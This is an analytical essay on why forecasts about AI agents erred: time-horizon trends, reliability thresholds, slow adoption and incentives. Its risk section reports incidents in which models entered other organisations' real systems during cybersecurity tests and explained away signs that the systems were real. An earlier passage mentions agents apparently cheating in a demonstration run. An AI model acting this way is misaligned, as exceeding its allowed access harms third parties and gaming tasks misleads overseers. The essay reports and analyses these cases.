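| Tasks | Self-contained, mostly easy to check | Whatever researchers chose to delegate |
| Human time | Measured or estimated for a skilled person new to the project | Estimated |
| Success | Mostly scored automatically | Judged by an AI classifier, leaving out unclear outcomes |

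If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the project, the difference in human times could explain much of the gap, because METR's contractors took at least five times as long as staff who knew the code.

Naam's critics have suggested that some of the tasks may have been impossible. If 15% of them were, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. In the half-life model, this would shorten the 80% horizon by almost three quarters, but the 50% horizon by only about a quarter. A fixed share of impossible tasks could therefore explain why the gap is wider at 80%, but not why the internal horizon grew slowly, so that part of Naam's argument still stands. However, researchers may have handed over more awkward tasks as agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

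Critics have also questioned his use of the Epoch index and suggested that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies he studied. Anthropic has not published comparable data, which Naam calls irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. The complaint is fair, because outsiders cannot check the claim behind the change in AI 2027's forecast dates.

Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, had earlier estimated a much smaller gap. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, it put the horizon on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies at a third to a half of METR's, and the horizon on large programming jobs that are easy to check at about 20 times METR's. By these estimates, the same agent's horizon could be 40 to 60 times as long on the second kind of work as on the first.

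### What both kinds of evidence support

An agent that usually needs help with a half-day task can still speed up research, because people can correct it when it goes wrong and run several at once. At OpenAI in August, agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a person, while people still set the priorities and judged the results. A large speedup at Anthropic is therefore compatible with short horizons at OpenAI.

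In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and that month it announced that it had succeeded. It defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The forecast was met on that definition, but it was premature if an intern must usually finish such tasks unaided. OpenAI's next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, is still open and needs an equally clear statement of how much human help is allowed.

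Combining the two sets of data gives estimates of when agents could do month-long research tasks. METR's trend reaches month-long tasks in about July 2027 at 50% success. If horizons on OpenAI's everyday research stay 14 times shorter, they are 3.8 doublings behind, or about 14 months at METR's latest rate. Agents would then reach 50% success on the month-long tasks that researchers actually delegate in about September 2028. At 80% success, with a 33-fold gap and a doubling every four months, the date would be around the end of 2029. If internal horizons keep growing more slowly than METR's, as Naam found between June and October, both dates are too early.

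## Working out what caused the errors

Forecasts were often far too cautious about what agents could do and too hopeful about when people could rely on them. The table sorts the verdicts by event, using "too low" and "too high" for numerical forecasts.

| Batch | Capability | Reliability | Deployment | Economic effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2020 | Overtaken: advanced mathematics. Premature: folding laundry, AGI by 1985 | Premature: telephone banking as good as human operators provide | Met: simple mail and scheduling agents on sale. Premature: agents in many consumer products | None scored |
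| 2023 | Overtaken: agents can only copy. Premature, if "could" means "will": an AI turns $100,000 into $1 million | Premature: reliable agents for narrow tasks by mid-2024 | Overtaken for programmers: one person supervises many AIs. Open: agents replace apps | None scored |
| The "year of agents" | Met: coding tasks of a few hours. Premature: an engineer's whole job | Premature: dependable bookings. Overtaken: coding agents need a decade | Met: a quarter of companies run pilots. Premature: a billion agents | Met at some companies, premature across many: agents change output |
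| Surveys and platforms | Overtaken: long-standing mathematics problems. Too low: four of five test scores for 2025 | Open, probably too low: 80% time horizon for December 2026 | Too low: AI companies' revenue, chatbots included | Too high: managers' expectations of job cuts |
| Trends and scenarios | Too low: time horizon if it doubled every seven months. Too high: SWE-bench in mid-2025 | Met: agents are unreliable in 2025. Almost certainly premature: 120-hour horizon at 80% | Met: few people use personal assistants in 2025. Too low: the leading company's revenue | Too high for 2025, perhaps too low for 2026: AI's speedup of research |

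The table includes only the clearest verdicts from each batch, so it shows the direction of the errors better than their frequency. Most of the forecasts whose dates were too late were about capability, while most forecasts about reliability gave dates that were too early. A cause that pushes dates in only one direction therefore can't explain all the errors.

### Demonstrations and clean tests

A demonstration needs only one success, so people who mistake it for typical performance will forecast capability roughly correctly but expect reliability too early. This explanation fits founders' promises of reliable agents by mid-2024 and the expectation that people could leave bookings to ChatGPT in 2025. It doesn't explain why researchers' forecasts about mathematics were decades too late.

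Demonstrations have become more impressive but not much easier to interpret. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, for $916.92. The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan examined the announcement with three colleagues in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. The "single prompt" was many thousands of lines long. The agents had appeared to cheat in an earlier run, so Google added safeguards and ran the task again. It did not report the total number of attempts. It also did not release the code or the logs, so outsiders could not check whether the agents had copied one of the many student operating systems online.

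Kapoor and Narayanan still counted the experiment as evidence that agents can work for very long periods on some tasks without getting stuck. That seems right, because one run can show what agents are capable of, though not how often they would succeed if somebody else tried.

Benchmarks avoid this problem by using many tasks, but the tasks are usually tidy. If tidy tests misled forecasters, forecasts of test scores should have been accurate and forecasts about whole jobs too early. The table partly shows this. The AI Digest respondents came within 25% of the result on every test for 2025, whereas forecasts that AI would do an engineer's whole job or replace bank telephone staff came too early. But agents can also improve quickly at messy work. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects, the best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, so anyone who took the first score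 as proof that agents couldn't do such work would have underestimated them.

One reason for the gap is that some failures occur only in real use. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss AI travel agents that must encounter such failures to learn from them. Collecting the data takes time, and travellers may not want to be test subjects.

Forecasters who disagree about much else accept that there is a gap between AI's benchmark scores and its reliability on everyday tasks. In late 2025, three AI 2027 co-authors published a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They thought AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029.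 They disagreed about how large the gap was and how long it would last.

### Slow adoption by organisations

The usual precedent for slow adoption is the electric motor, which the economic historian Paul David studied. Electric generating stations opened in London and New York in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) puts the share at just over half in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Manufacturing output relative to the labour and capital that went into it grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year in the 1920s.

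Factory owners waited to electrify because their steam-driven plants still worked and replacing them did not pay. Three changes ended the delay: electricity became cheaper, companies were building new factories anyway, and the end of mass immigration from Europe helped to raise real industrial wages by 50% to 70% within a decade. Industry also needed architects and engineers who could design electric factories, and Pethokoukis (2023), in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, quotes David on how long it took to train enough of them.

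Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar argument about AI in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, but its effects to take decades. Narayanan's slides based on the essay separate four stages: new methods, useful products, early adoption, and adaptation. A later guide in AI as Normal Technology explains that progress in the first stage does not remove the obstacles in the others, which include habits, regulation and the structure of organisations. The essay's prediction of slow effects therefore doesn't depend on AI improving slowly.

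The guide also distinguishes between making a feature available and getting people to use it. Nearly a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

If slow adoption were the main cause of the errors, forecasts about capability would be about right, those about use would be too early, and those about economic effects would be too early by even more. The last column of the table fits this fairly well. AI barely changed company profits between 2025 and 2026, and managers expected more job cuts than they later reported. The deployment column fits less well, since spending on AI exceeded the forecasts. Programmers also changed their habits within months. Most of the more than 300 software developers Newport surveyed in *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* had moved from writing code to instructing agents.

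AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the best-known reply to the essay, predicts rapid adoption of this kind. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones will determine the pace. Doctors can open ChatGPT today, even though their hospital may take years to buy an AI system. The reply adds that the adopters who matter most are the AI companies, the government and the military. The AI companies have few regulations to satisfy and can use new models immediately to speed up research.

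The two sides disagree even about how many doctors use chatbots. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. Different samples and questions could explain much of the gap, as they do in surveys of companies that use agents.

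Coding agents provide evidence for both sides. They spread quickly, as the reply implies they would, but have not caused the mass layoffs that some people expected. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, compare knowledge work to a sandwich with three layers: deciding what to do, doing it and delivering the result. AI compresses the middle layer, and they argue that better models alone will not compress the other two. The past year's evidence supports this description, but a year is too short to establish that the outer layers will keep resisting compression.

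Slow adoption is also a poor explanation for most of the disappointments between 2023 and 2025, because the products often failed at the job, and a company has good reason to refuse an agent that fails half the time. Slow adoption is to blame only when agents worked and people still held back. Anthropic found one such case, in which users gave Claude Code less autonomy than it could handle, although the most dramatic comparison behind this finding was exaggerated.

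### Incentives and definitions

The optimism of people who sell agents probably did not cause most of the errors, because some forecasters with nothing to sell were also too optimistic. Herbert Simon was decades too early, and academic researchers in 2016 expected AI to fold laundry by 2022. But AI 2027, also written by people with nothing to sell, described the agents of mid-2025 more accurately than several executives had.

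Mark Zuckerberg's two January 2025 forecasts about AI engineers are a better test because the speaker and the month are the same. The cautious one he gave investors did better than the bolder one he made on a podcast. One example can't prove that the audience made the difference, but it is a reason to look for what executives tell investors.

Sceptics may have motives too. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, oliviahelens suspects that their essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true.

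Shifting definitions, by contrast, allow very different verdicts on the same forecasts. In the 2025 batch, nine forecasts by executives of AI and software companies have passed their deadlines and can be scored under at least one reading. Seven were premature on the strictest readings, but only one, Marc Benioff's forecast of a billion agents, was premature on the most generous. How well informed the industry looks therefore depends more on the meaning of words such as "engineer" and "the code" than on what happened in 2025.

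Definitions of AGI cause the same problem. OpenAI's 2018 definition required systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Kapoor and Narayanan object that this describes the world as well as the AI. No AI, however capable, can outperform medical researchers if society won't let it experiment on people. Anyone who uses this definition to forecast when AGI will arrive is also forecasting laws and employers' choices.

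Vague wording can't explain errors on fixed measures, though. Forecasters were wrong about SWE-bench scores and laundry because they misjudged the pace of progress.

### Fast trends that forecasters did not extend

People often expect steady gains when growth is compounding. Suppose an agent's time horizon has just risen from 30 minutes to an hour in four months. Adding another 30 minutes every four months gives 3.5 hours after 20 months. Doubling every four months gives 32 hours, about nine times as much.

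This mistake should make forecasts too late, mainly for capabilities that are already improving fast, and the error should grow with how far ahead the forecast looks. The first column of the table fits this pattern well. Surveys of researchers were decades too late on mathematics, while the AI Digest respondents, who looked only a year ahead, made much smaller errors. The joint statement of late 2025 also underestimated progress, predicting that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. AI made such discoveries in mathematics within about a year, unless "independently" means that it must also choose the problem.

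Extending every trend would not have prevented the errors. Benchmark scores have to rise more slowly as they near 100%, as they did on SWE-bench, where some forecasters expected too much. Laundry had no comparable trend to extend. Society's reactions are even harder to predict. AI as Normal Technology calls Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about the technology eerily accurate, but says those about its social effects were mostly wrong even in direction, which he conceded.

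The two most convincing explanations are that forecasters didn't extend fast trends, which made their capability forecasts too late, and that they confused capability with reliability, which made their forecasts of useful agents too early. Incentives and loose definitions made the second error worse. How much that error matters depends on the job, because some jobs tolerate far more failures than others.

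### How reliable an agent must be to save time

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the difference. A job takes a person 60 minutes, and an agent that costs nothing to run succeeds at it with probability *p*.

If the person spends 15 minutes checking each attempt and redoes the failures by hand, the job takes 15 + 60 × (1 − *p*) minutes of human time on average. This is less than 60 if *p* is above 25%. If nobody checks and each failure costs *F* minutes to put right, the average is *F* × (1 − *p*), and the agent saves time if

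*p* > 1 − 60/*F*

The threshold is 67% if a failure costs 180 minutes and 99% if it costs 6,000.

| How people use the agent | Success rate needed | Minutes saved per job at 20% success | At 50% | At 90% | At 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check for 15 minutes, redo failures | 25% | −3 | 15 | 39 | 45 |
| No check, failure costs 180 minutes | 67% | −84 | −30 | 42 | 59 |
| No check, failure costs 6,000 minutes | 99% | −4,740 | −2,940 | −540 | 30 |

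In the model, a 15-minute check that would catch 6,000-minute failures is worth doing unless the agent succeeds more than 99.75% of the time. The 99% threshold therefore applies where a check is impossible or comes too late, for instance when an agent is speaking to a customer on the telephone.

This helps explain why coding came first. Programmers can run tests and throw away bad code before it does any damage, so their jobs often resemble the one in the first row. Even in these jobs, an agent can be too weak to help. Devin succeeded at 15% of the tasks in an independent trial in January 2025, and at that success rate it would waste six minutes per job in the model.

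Agents save less time on small errands than one might expect, because people still have to check the results. If booking a restaurant takes three minutes and checking the booking takes two, an agent needs a 67% success rate to break even, and a perfect one would save only a minute. An agent for these errands becomes attractive only once people trust it enough to stop checking.

Under the half-life model, an agent needs a 50% time horizon of 30 minutes to succeed at an hour-long job 25% of the time, about 1 hour 43 minutes to succeed 67% of the time, and 69 hours to succeed 99% of the time. If the horizon doubles every four months, agents reach the 67% threshold roughly seven months after the 25% threshold, and the 99% threshold roughly 21 months after that. On METR's tasks, the best agents had passed 30 minutes by February 2025, the month when Anthropic previewed Claude Code. In November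 2026 their horizon was about 40 hours. The wait for 99% is probably longer than the model implies, because some hour-long jobs are much harder for real agents than others.

The model also explains why use can jump after years of disappointment. Improving an agent saves no time on a job until the agent's success rate reaches the job's threshold, and the jump is larger if many jobs have similar thresholds. Suppose a company has 100 kinds of job. Ten need a success rate below 60%, and another 60 need one between 60% and 70%. When the agent improves from 60% to 70%, the number worth giving to it rises from ten to 70.

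In practice, the threshold is higher because writing instructions takes time, agents cost money, and checks miss some mistakes. People also misjudge whether an agent has passed it. The developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down, so people may start using an agent before it is worth using.

### What the errors mean for arguments about risk

Some arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe assume that capable agents will arrive, and a missed deadline is only weak evidence that they never will. Suppose somebody gives a 90% chance that such agents will arrive within 30 years, with every year equally likely, and a 10% chance that they never will. Three years without them would lower the 90% only to 89%. If the same person had spread the 90% evenly over four years instead, it would fall to 69%. Missed deadlines are therefore a good reason to distrust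 confident short forecasts, but a much weaker reason to dismiss the danger.

The forecasts that underestimated progress deserve at least as much attention as those that overestimated it. Of the five tests in the 2025 survey, respondents were furthest below the actual result on Cybench, which measures hacking ability, so anyone who had planned defences around the median forecast would have been unprepared.

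Harm may also require less reliability than useful work. An employee who succeeded 5% of the time would be useless, but an attacker who made 50 independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, would have a 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%, chance of succeeding at least once. The calculation overstates the danger if the attempts all fail for the same reason or the first one alerts the defenders. Still, slow adoption offers little protection, because an attacker does not have to persuade a large organisation to change how it works. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this, but their more optimistic view of misuse depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and on making society better able to withstand attacks.

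Accidents can follow from rare events too. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its models entered other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. An initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents, which together involved six runs. An agent would have to do useful work far more often than that to attract customers.

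Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. It found no evidence that they had goals beyond the assigned task or had tried to conceal what they had done. The incidents are good evidence that an agent can cause harm while pursuing its assigned task, but they do not show that agents will seek power. They also show that reliability matters for safety as well as usefulness, since Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed a problem this severe.

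Unreliability counts against some risk arguments, at least in the short term. An AI that tried to gain power over many months while escaping notice would need a long series of successes. If agents remain erratic, that danger should arrive later than one-off attacks and accidents. The joint statement records disagreement among its writers about when it might arrive, if ever, but they all oppose giving today's AI autonomous control over critical systems.

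### A checklist for the next forecast

- **Event:** Does the forecast concern capability, reliability, deployment or economic effect? If it covers more than one, each needs its own date.
- **Wording:** What result would prove it wrong? If "may" or "agent" would let the forecaster claim success either way, ask for a probability and a definition.
- **Evidence:** How many attempts preceded the successful demonstration, and how much help did people give?
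- **Required success rate:** How long does the job take, how long does a check take, and what does an undetected failure cost?
- **Trend:** Has anyone measured progress on this kind of task? If so, extend the trend and ask why the forecast differs. If not, allow a much wider range of dates.
- **Adoption:** Can one person decide to use the agent, or must an organisation, a regulator or a customer agree?
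- **Incentives:** What does the speaker gain from an early date or a late one, and have they made a more cautious forecast elsewhere?
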